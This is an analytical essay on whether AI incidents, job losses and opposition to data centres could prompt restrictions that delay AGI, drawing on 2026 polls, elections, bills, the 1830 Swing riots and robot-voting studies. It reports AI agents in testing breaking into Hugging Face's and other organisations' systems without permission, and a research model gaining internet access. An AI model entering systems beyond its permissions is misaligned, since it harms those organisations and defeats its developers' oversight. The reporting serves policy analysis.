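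Klee thinks AI will have a similar accident before AGI, because less capable systems will already be in wide use. In one of his scenarios, an automated security system keeps a school locked during a shooting, and parents win a rule that a human must be able to override any AI. In another, a drug cartel uses AI, and the American drug enforcement agency claims authority over the whole technology. Klee accepts that neither incident would end AI development. He expects such rules to accumulate until a new model is as slow and expensive to produce as a new drug, or even a new nuclear plant.

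The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because American reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, including two in 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. Klee points out that reactor construction peaked worldwide in 1979, but because reactors take years to build, that peak reflected much earlier decisions.

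After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for months, and new safety rules made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete. The accident may also have prevented orders from recovering later. Even so, American utilities opened around 50 more reactors after 1979. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that an accident can hurt a technology that is already losing customers, but AI companies in 2026 had fast-growing revenue. A utility that gave up on nuclear power could also burn coal instead, whereas a company that gives up on better AI has no obvious substitute.

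Klee's case also requires other countries to stop developing AI. He argues that Chinese officials would adopt Western fears about AI because their government suppresses anything that threatens its control. That is possible, but France opened most of its reactors in the decade after the Three Mile Island accident. If one capable country likewise kept developing AI after an accident, AGI would be delayed only by the time that country needed to reach the frontier.

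### The 2026 breaches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other cases in which their agents entered outside organisations' systems without permission.

These incidents come close to the definition of a warning shot, and they allow a first test of the five steps. The harm was limited, but people disagreed about what to blame. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the early rhetoric "very overblown" in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026). She said that OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards for the test and that the system was showing the kind of skill the test was meant to measure. People who blame the test will want better testing, while those who blame the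 technology are more likely to want a slowdown.

It is hard to tell how much the breaches changed public opinion. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. In January, 59% of registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In early October, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. The breaches may not explain the gap, because the questions differed. A majority was also already worried before July.

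The table lists the main responses, counting the days from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' role.

| Date (2026) | Response | Days later | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce two bills on frontier AI | 2 | None unless passed |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 28 | Company's own choice |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces a pause of several weeks in its riskier training | 41 | Company's own choice |
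| 9 September | California's governor signs two AI bills | 50 | Law, but about audits |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | 53 | None |
| By 14 September | Trump refuses to slow AI | 55 | He can veto a federal law |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | 61 | Company's own choice |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | 70 | Voluntary |
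| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe | Began before 21 July | Legal inquiry, no limit on training |

Only the companies slowed any training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

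OpenAI's September pause followed a new incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during its two pauses, it would have lost 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The hold on its largest run may have added to that.

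The two California laws are the only new binding rules in the table. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a critical newsletter article, reports that the laws created the first state framework for independent audits of AI, and that OpenAI had opposed them until that week. Audits may make a company more careful but do not stop it from training a larger model.

The White House Accord is weaker still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies also promised to stop their models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways, which closely matches the summer's incidents. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next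 day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

Trump gave competition as his reason for refusing a slowdown, which is the competition loop described at the start. Hendrix quotes him as telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Odds on a response to a warning shot

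In 2023, about 20 forecasters and experts tried to estimate the chance of this kind of response at a two-day workshop held by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They put the chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used in training runs at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and 10% otherwise.

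They defined such a catastrophe as a disaster that leads a senior official in the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China to express concern publicly. The participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, but thought that restrictions would probably not follow in time.

By these numbers, a catastrophe lowers the chance of no restrictions from 90% to 70%, as it would if the catastrophe itself had a 22% chance of triggering them. Three catastrophes before the deadline, each with the same effect, would raise the chance of restrictions to 58%. That chance would be lower if people got used to such events, and higher if each one made the next more alarming.

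On average, only five or six people answered each of the workshop's questions, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative. The 20-point gap may overstate the effect of a catastrophe, because faster AI progress could make both catastrophes and restrictions more likely.

A government may regulate AI without a disaster to prompt it. The workshop's participants also gave a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. Only months later, in October 2023, President Biden's executive order imposed a requirement of this kind, although there had been no AI catastrophe. The participants had underestimated the chance of such a rule, but it didn't last, as Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

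### Fading attention

A policy window can close quickly, as events in the American Senate show. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. On 15 September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

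A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was nearly gone. On 29 September, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the main talks had stalled. Belmore (2026) then described in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* how one party's objection had blocked another senator's bill. The apparent momentum had lasted less than three weeks.

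How much an incident matters depends on whether the pressure it creates fades or lasts until there is a better opportunity to regulate. Suppose an incident initially adds 4 percentage points to the monthly chance of a binding slowdown. If that effect halves every month, the incident has about a 6% chance of ever causing one. If the effect stays constant for a year, the chance is 38%.

This pressure shows signs of lasting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and a spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority from January, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the stalled talks, also hoped for agreement on catastrophic risks in the new Congress. But Trump can veto a bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore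 treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

The next response could also be faster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new bipartisan group of House members who plan to assess the causes of AI incidents soon after they happen and advise Congress. If this shortens the kind of argument over blame that followed the July breach, forecasters should not assume that the next incident will take as long to produce a law as this one.

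### Security fixes instead of slowdowns

Even a lasting response may do little to delay AGI, because the obvious answer to a security failure is better security. OpenAI used its September pause to cut its research systems off from the internet and have AI agents look for ways out of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws the agents found and restarted training on 1 October. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them, but from the company's point of view, the repairs removed the reason for the pause.

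Most of the bills in Congress are similar. The FRONTIER Act, one of the two House bills of 23 July, would require risk management, audits and incident reports. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that it sets no maximum level of catastrophic risk and that much of it is not very binding. As introduced, it would also prevent states from adding certain requirements. A federal law passed after an accident could therefore remove some constraints on AI progress, although a later outline from one of the bill's sponsors would let states keep stricter rules.

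Its companion, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to slowing AI development. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured tests. The sponsors cited the July breach as a reason for the law, but the law might not have applied to it, because the breach began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

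A later bill would require the government to review a model before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would take 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Like OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, the review would delay products more than it would delay AGI.

Some politicians also want to punish AI companies in ways that would make a coordinated slowdown harder. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley wants developers to pay for damage done by agents they design recklessly. This liability could make developers more cautious. He also rejects any exemption from antitrust law. Because that law limits agreements between competitors, companies that wanted to slow down together might worry that their agreement was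 illegal.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that hype about the July breach pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. AI Central goes further and claims that the companies largely wrote the response to their own mistake, with rules that small competitors would struggle to afford. It also complains that audits and outside evaluators would do nothing about badly designed tests, which seems too strong, since a good evaluator might notice a bad test.

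One proposal would clearly slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. But by late November, Congress had not passed even the milder bills, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### Cause and coincidence

AI Central attributes all of early September's activity to the July breach, but it also describes other causes. Amodei named the breach as one of two developments that changed his mind, and the senators drafting a bill had cited Anthropic's disclosures about weapons research. AI was also becoming more capable, and an election was approaching. Any of these other factors could have produced some of the same responses without the breach.

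Several proposals were older than the breach, as Kingdon would expect. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, notes that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June. Anthropic had also been promoting its own proposals for a federal law since June. The FTC probe cannot have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure, because Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the probe began before it. A forecaster who counted everything announced after 21 July as an effect of the breach would overestimate the effect of incidents.

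The evidence that incidents caused a response is strongest for the company pauses. OpenAI stopped training on the day of its September incident, cited the incident as the reason, and resumed after making repairs. For legislation, the clearest case is the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But introducing a bill is easy, and this one was still in committee four months later.

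With more incidents, researchers could compare companies, states or countries that had one with those that did not, but only if companies disclosed them. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, warns that a company may hide a failure if reporting it could lead to punishment or a shutdown. Stronger penalties could therefore reduce the number of reported incidents even as AI became more dangerous. A trigger function based on those reports would then predict less regulation while the reasons for it were growing.

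## Job losses as a trigger for political restrictions

Companies can hide security failures more easily than job losses, and most voters can imagine losing their own jobs. Unemployment is therefore a plausible cause of a backlash against AI.

Job losses will delay AGI only if four things happen. AI must displace workers. People must blame AI for it, rather than immigrants or foreign competition. Their anger must affect elections or legislation. And politicians must choose a remedy that slows the development of frontier models, rather than benefits, retraining or rules on hiring and firing. There is good evidence that automation changes votes, but much less that it leads to remedies that slow AI development.

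### Jobs lost so far

The best-known warning sign of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study in which the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen track young workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. In their August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

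A 19% gap for this group is small in national terms. If such workers made up 2% of the workforce, the gap would amount to about 0.4% of all jobs. Part of it could also come from extra hiring in the occupations used for comparison.

Remote work could also explain the gap. People can do many of the jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, from home. Beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so employers with remote teams may prefer experienced staff whether or not they use AI. If AI is the cause, the gap should also appear in exposed jobs that people do in an office, and it should widen as AI improves.

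The true cause of job losses may matter less politically than what people believe caused them. A graduate who can't find work and has read that AI is taking entry-level jobs may blame AI whether or not AI is the cause.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Fairly small job losses have caused serious unrest before. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. England had more than 3,000 riots over the next two years, named after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name signed on threatening letters to farmers. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive.

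*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without one and 26.1% in parishes with one.

This comparison alone can't show that machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew badly in heavy English clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their politics. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, but not in earlier decades.

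By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. But the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records included about one machine in nine, the effect per actual machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. That is still large, since the average parish had 0.3 riots.

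Threshing machines raised winter unemployment by only about two percentage points before the Swing riots of 1830, so a forecaster who expects trouble only once unemployment reaches 10% or 20% may wait too long. But the labourers also had other grievances, including a poor harvest and the loss of common land, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium may have encouraged them. The threshing machine was invented in 1786, 44 years before the riots, and spread quickly only after 1810.

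The link between machines and riots was also weaker where workers had other jobs nearby. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller samples. If it holds for AI, the political reaction will depend on whether displaced workers can find other jobs. AI that takes over one occupation leaves other jobs open to them, but AI that is close to AGI may take over those too.

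The government sent in the army rather than restrict the machines, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The rioters may still have slowed the technology by making farmers afraid to buy it. The working-paper version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017, revised 2019), compared parishes where riots had occurred with parishes at an average distance from a riot. The more distant parishes adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery over the next two decades and had a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots.

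These results are weaker evidence than the link between machines and riots, and the published article leaves them out. They compare places with each other, so some of the missing activity may have moved elsewhere. The patent comparison excluded parishes near the 15 main manufacturing centres, whose inventors registered 75% of patents in the years after the riots. Even if every other parish had lost a quarter of its inventors, national patenting would have fallen by only about 8%.

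AI has a similar geography. The people who lose work to it may live far from the few places where companies develop it, so local resistance could slow its adoption without much affecting the development of the next model. To slow development, displaced workers would need to influence a national government, or local politics in the places where companies build their data centres.

### Robots and votes

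Unlike the labourers of 1830, most workers today can vote. Several studies have asked whether industrial robots changed how they did so.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 with Mitt Romney's in 2012 across 3,108 American counties. They estimated the increase in robots in each area from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had added nationally. They also used each area's industries in 1980, to reduce the risk that a local shock had affected both robots and votes. In their preferred estimate, each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's share by 1.3 percentage points.

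Frey and colleagues then calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10% less. If it had hardly grown at all, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But her calculated margin in Pennsylvania was 0.01 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. When they used European robot adoption to check the result, the estimate with all their controls was too imprecise to confirm it. The evidence that robots helped Trump is much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

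European elections show a similar pattern. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 elections in 14 countries, using robot adoption elsewhere in Europe to separate the technology's effect from local conditions. One standard deviation more exposure to robots raised radical-right parties' share of a region's vote by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7%. Left-wing parties did not gain, although they had traditionally advocated compensating workers.

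Because regional averages can hide differences between neighbours, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) estimated the exposure of individual voters in 13 countries. It based the estimates on the jobs that people of each voter's age, sex and education would probably have held before industrial robots were introduced, because automation may already have affected which job a voter holds now. According to Bocconi University, where the three authors work, support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, compared with average support of around 5%.

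Robots mostly displaced factory workers, while current AI is better at office work. Graduates might react differently from factory workers, since they have more savings and often more liberal views. But in *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, graduates' party preferences also vary with how vulnerable they feel to technology, which gives some reason to expect a similar reaction.

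### Who gets the blame

These votes did not lead to a campaign against robots. Trump's 2016 campaign focused on jobs, globalisation and immigration. Although the spread of robots had helped him win, ten years later he was refusing to slow AI.

People often blame job losses from automation on something else. Anelli and colleagues cite two examples. Di Tella and Rodrik found that people wanted protection from imports even when technology had caused the job losses. In an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, participants proposed laying off more immigrants when a company was automating than when it was restructuring for unspecified reasons. So automation can make people angrier about immigration without turning them against the technology.

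Some people without jobs blame technology. In a 2014 poll of Americans without jobs, which Frey and colleagues discuss, 35% of those able to work said that being replaced by technology was a reason they weren't working, and 32% named jobs going overseas. Respondents could give several reasons, so the poll doesn't show which they thought most important.

AI companies may find it harder than robot makers to escape blame for job losses, because many voters use chatbots and know which companies make them, while few could name a manufacturer of welding robots. Employers may also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, since this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Blame could then grow faster than the number of jobs lost to AI.

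### What people ask for

If lawmakers who respond to job losses have only a 15% chance of choosing to slow frontier development, the chance that job losses lead to such a slowdown is at most 15%, even if mass layoffs and public anger are certain. The 15% is illustrative, but because of this limit, forecasters should spend more effort on predicting which remedy lawmakers would choose than on predicting the exact unemployment rate.

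Polls suggest that people want restrictions, not just money. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, reported by Frey and colleagues, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper, and 85% supported restricting machines to dangerous jobs. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues found that workers in Spain who worried about being displaced wanted the government to slow technological change but did not especially want more compensation.

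This is evidence against the view that benefits will be enough to satisfy displaced workers. But these questions were mainly about machines in workplaces, and a government could ban AI from half of all occupations while still letting companies train any model they liked.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found broad support for regulating AI, with no difference between occupations. It concludes that worries about jobs are widely shared. Support for regulation may instead come mainly from other concerns, since otherwise people in the most threatened occupations should want it more.

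When the survey also asked people to choose between designs for regulation, they preferred international to national rules more clearly for military AI than for workplace AI. A rule about who can be fired works within a single country, so people worried about work have less reason to ask for the kind of international agreement that could slow every leading developer.

Existing employment rules restrict the use of AI rather than its development. California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone protects workers from an unaccountable system, but an employer can comply by having a manager make the decision. The ban doesn't stop the employer from replacing the worker with AI or restrict the training of a better model. Some European radical-right parties have proposed taxing companies that adopt robots, which would discourage automation more directly, but the tax would still fall on the use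 of the technology.

Rules on use could still slow development by reducing the revenue that pays for it. In the forecast by Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a rule that permanently cut hardware spending by a fifth would delay developers by about five weeks, and one that halved it would delay them by about three and a half months. Both figures assume that spending then keeps growing at its old rate. If a restriction made investors expect much smaller markets, spending could also grow more slowly, and the delay would then increase every year.

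Compensation could even make restrictions on AI less likely. If higher taxes on AI companies pay for generous benefits, displaced workers may have less reason to demand a moratorium, and the government will lose more revenue if it imposes one. Colantone sees automation as easier to compensate for than import competition, because the firms that adopt robots are growing and produce wealth that a government can redistribute. The same could be true of AI if the companies earn their profits where the government can tax them.

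Frey and colleagues point out that before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often banned labour-saving technology because they feared unrest. Britain's government was the first to consistently support mechanisation, despite many petitions to Parliament against it. Most of the workers who suffered had no vote. Governments may therefore not always protect a profitable technology, although those earlier rulers banned existing machines rather than research into better ones.

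### Fear of job losses before the losses arrive

If fear of job losses is enough to prompt a political reaction, politicians might restrict AI years before unemployment rises. In a 2017 Pew survey, 72% of Americans were already worried about a future in which computers and robots could do many human jobs.

Experiments give little support to the idea that job losses trigger political restrictions on AI. In Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), American workers read about the present and future effects of automation on employment. This convinced them that automation threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade policy.

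In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang gave Americans forecasts that highly capable AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about jobs but had little effect on their support for government responses such as retraining or a basic income.

These null results are evidence against the idea that forecasts or news reports of job losses would trigger restrictions on their own. They are weaker evidence about actual layoffs, because reading a paragraph affects people much less than losing a job or watching a neighbour lose one. Many participants had probably also heard similar predictions before. Neither experiment focused on a moratorium on frontier models, so fear of unemployment could still increase support for one.

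*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. This seems to conflict with the experiments, but the survey only measured a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be more likely to see AI as dangerous. Fear of job losses may allow politicians to act more than it pressures them to. Actual losses would also give organised groups, such as unions in affected industries and the parents of unemployed graduates, a reason to keep pressing for action.

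### When the losses come too late

Even a strong political reaction to job losses can delay AGI only if it comes before AGI does. If Scott Alexander is right that AGI will probably take more than three years to spread through knowledge work, the largest job losses will come too late to prompt restrictions that could delay it.

The table assumes that workers lose their jobs three years after AI can replace them, rather than immediately, as in the earlier model of unemployment. Employers need time to buy the software, reorganise the work and learn to trust the results. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier model.

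| Time until AGI | Out of work when AGI arrives, no delay | With a three-year delay | With the delay, one year before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 years | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| 2 years | 13% | 0% | 0% |

With the delay, the fastest path causes no unemployment before AGI, because AGI arrives before employers have acted on any of the progress. The last column matters if a moratorium takes a year to pass. A trigger based on actual job losses could therefore be weakest in the futures where AGI comes soonest, although Leicht expects faster change to provoke a stronger reaction. In that case, the trigger would widen the range of possible AGI dates.

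The delay may shrink as AI improves, because a system that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than one that does a few tasks. Employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, and the gap for young workers may be an early example of this. Political restrictions that slow AI before AGI would then depend on early job losses that are small nationally but concentrated in a few occupations or regions, as they were in 1830.

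Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of AGI requires deployment at scale, so most of the job losses must come before AGI, and voters would have years to respond. Job losses deserve much less weight in a forecast of when AI will first be *able* to do the work.

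## From public hostility to limits on data centres

American voters restricted AI in 2026 without waiting for mass layoffs. Most of the restrictions apply to data centres, which need land, water and a great deal of electricity. Companies use the chips in these buildings to run their AI models and train better ones, so a shortage of places to put the chips could slow progress towards AGI.

### What the polls asked

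Hendrix gives the wording of the main 2026 polls on the pace of AI, and Alberto (2026) compiles polls on data centres in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*.

| Pollster | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
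| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
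| Gallup | Published in May, 1,000 adults | Do you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your area? | 71% oppose (48% strongly), about a quarter favour |

In polls less than two weeks apart, 55% of CBS's respondents and 77% of Quinnipiac's wanted companies to stop or slow down. Quinnipiac's question was probably easier to support because it included a reason for the delay and an end point.

The public's wishes also conflict. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Many people therefore want a slower industry that still stays ahead of China. They don't have an obvious party to vote for, either. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

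Comparisons between different pollsters' figures are weak evidence of trends. The share of respondents who said AI was developing too quickly was 59% in a Fox News poll in January, 44% in a Politico and Public First poll in May, and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in September. Opinion probably didn't fall by 15 points and then rise by 20.

Polls that repeated a question are more useful, and Alberto lists several:

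- Pew found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 50% in 2025.
- Change Research found that 26% of voters opposed data centre construction in their area in March 2025, and 65% in April 2026.
- In Wisconsin, 55% of voters told Marquette in October 2025 that the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits. Four months later, 70% did.
- In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the share of voters comfortable with one nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026.

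Concern about AI in general rose by 13 points in four years, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, while opposition to local data centres rose by 39 points in 13 months. About half of the opponents in Gallup's poll cited the use of resources such as water and energy, and others mentioned quality of life or the economy.

This suggests that construction provokes the hostility more directly than capability does. The hostility still depends indirectly on AI progress, because investors pay for data centres when they expect AI to improve. But a trigger function for this kind of backlash should depend on the amount of construction and electricity prices. If better algorithms led to AGI with few new data centres, voters would have much less to object to.

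### The November elections

The midterms on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and many of the winners had campaigned against data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on new data centres and beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, 57% to 41%. According to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026), the Democrats who won in Ohio and Georgia had also called for some form of pause. The Associated Press's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* cites a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch, in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stricter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoria.

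Voters also decided dozens of local measures. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that 40 of 41 restrictive measures passed, including a ban in Alhambra, California, which won 82% of the vote. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a count of 44.

These results came from fewer places than the total suggests. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, cautions that the measures varied in kind and that 21 were in Ohio. Truthout counts 11 bans and seven lesser restrictions among those that passed there. Clark (2026), in *Data Centers Are on the Ballot*, notes that some measures nationally were only advisory, and that one committee, Conserve Ohio, helped put proposed bans on the ballot in 10 Ohio towns. Opponents organise votes where they expect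 to win, so a success rate above 90% does not mean that nine in ten American towns would ban data centres.

It is harder to tell how much the issue affected the elections for Congress and governor. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But in NBC's October poll, only 3% had named them as the most important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible because a voter can consider an issue crucial without ranking it first.

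The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Trump was unpopular for many reasons other than AI. Petrol cost $4.11 a gallon, a record for an election day, and about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favourable to AI. This is weak evidence that they lost because of AI, since many Republicans who kept their seats may have had similar records.

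If 3% of voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of data centres, the margin would change by 6 percentage points. That would have been enough to decide Ohio's Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won by 4.9 points after attacking his opponent over data centres, but not the race for governor of Texas, which Hinojosa won by 16. The number of voters who actually switched is unknown.

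Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests the issue mattered but no longer distinguished the parties, because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Some evidence supports this. Abbott had paused permits in Texas before the election, and the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio had called for a temporary halt to approvals. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

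If both parties accept a restriction, it no longer depends on which party wins elections. Their broadest agreement, however, is about electricity bills. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to protect other customers from the costs of large new power users, but the bill later stalled in the Senate. A proposal for a national data centre moratorium, promoted by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, has far less support.

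Even with majority support, a national law to slow AI would have to get past Trump's veto, but a town can restrict a data centre by its own vote. Hostility to AI therefore affects land use soonest, though a town's decision has little influence over which models companies train.

### How much capacity the restrictions delay

Analysts measure a data centre's capacity by the power it can use, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Estimates of how much capacity the restrictions affect differ widely, mainly because they measure different things.

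Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), which is hostile to the moratoria, quotes Goldman Sachs as saying that the states where Democrats were likely to add restrictions held "roughly 45% of planned US data center capacity". Texas alone had about 25%. These figures measure the capacity planned in those states, not the amount Goldman expected them to block. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that the bank told investors to expect "short-term" moratoria.

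ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, stopped approving connections for large new data centres in August, pending an audit due by 10 December. In September, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. The regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa. She has promised a new pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections.

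Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that this pause would delay about 3 GW of capacity if it lasted until new rules took effect in September 2027. Only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built still needs approval, and some Texas developers may file early to get ahead of a pause.

| Source of estimate | Capacity | What it measures |
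|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 45% of planned US capacity | Plans in states likely to add restrictions |
| GLJ Research, an investment adviser | 13 GW | Additions in Texas that Hinojosa's win could stall |
| Rystad Energy | About 3 GW | Delay if a new Texas pause lasts until September 2027 |
| Rystad Energy | Over 10 GW | Delay if pauses last another year |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 2.3 GW | Delay from local moratoria and New York's pause, excluding Texas's state pause |

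The GLJ figure comes from CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* and predates the regulator's decision to resume its reviews.

SemiAnalysis checked restrictions against individual projects before the election. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), a moratorium delays a data centre only if it covers the site, applies to a permit that the developer still needs, and lasts longer than other causes of delay. In Michigan, 45 moratoria affected almost no planned capacity. A Pennsylvania township did delay a project, by adopting its moratorium before the developer had filed for approval.

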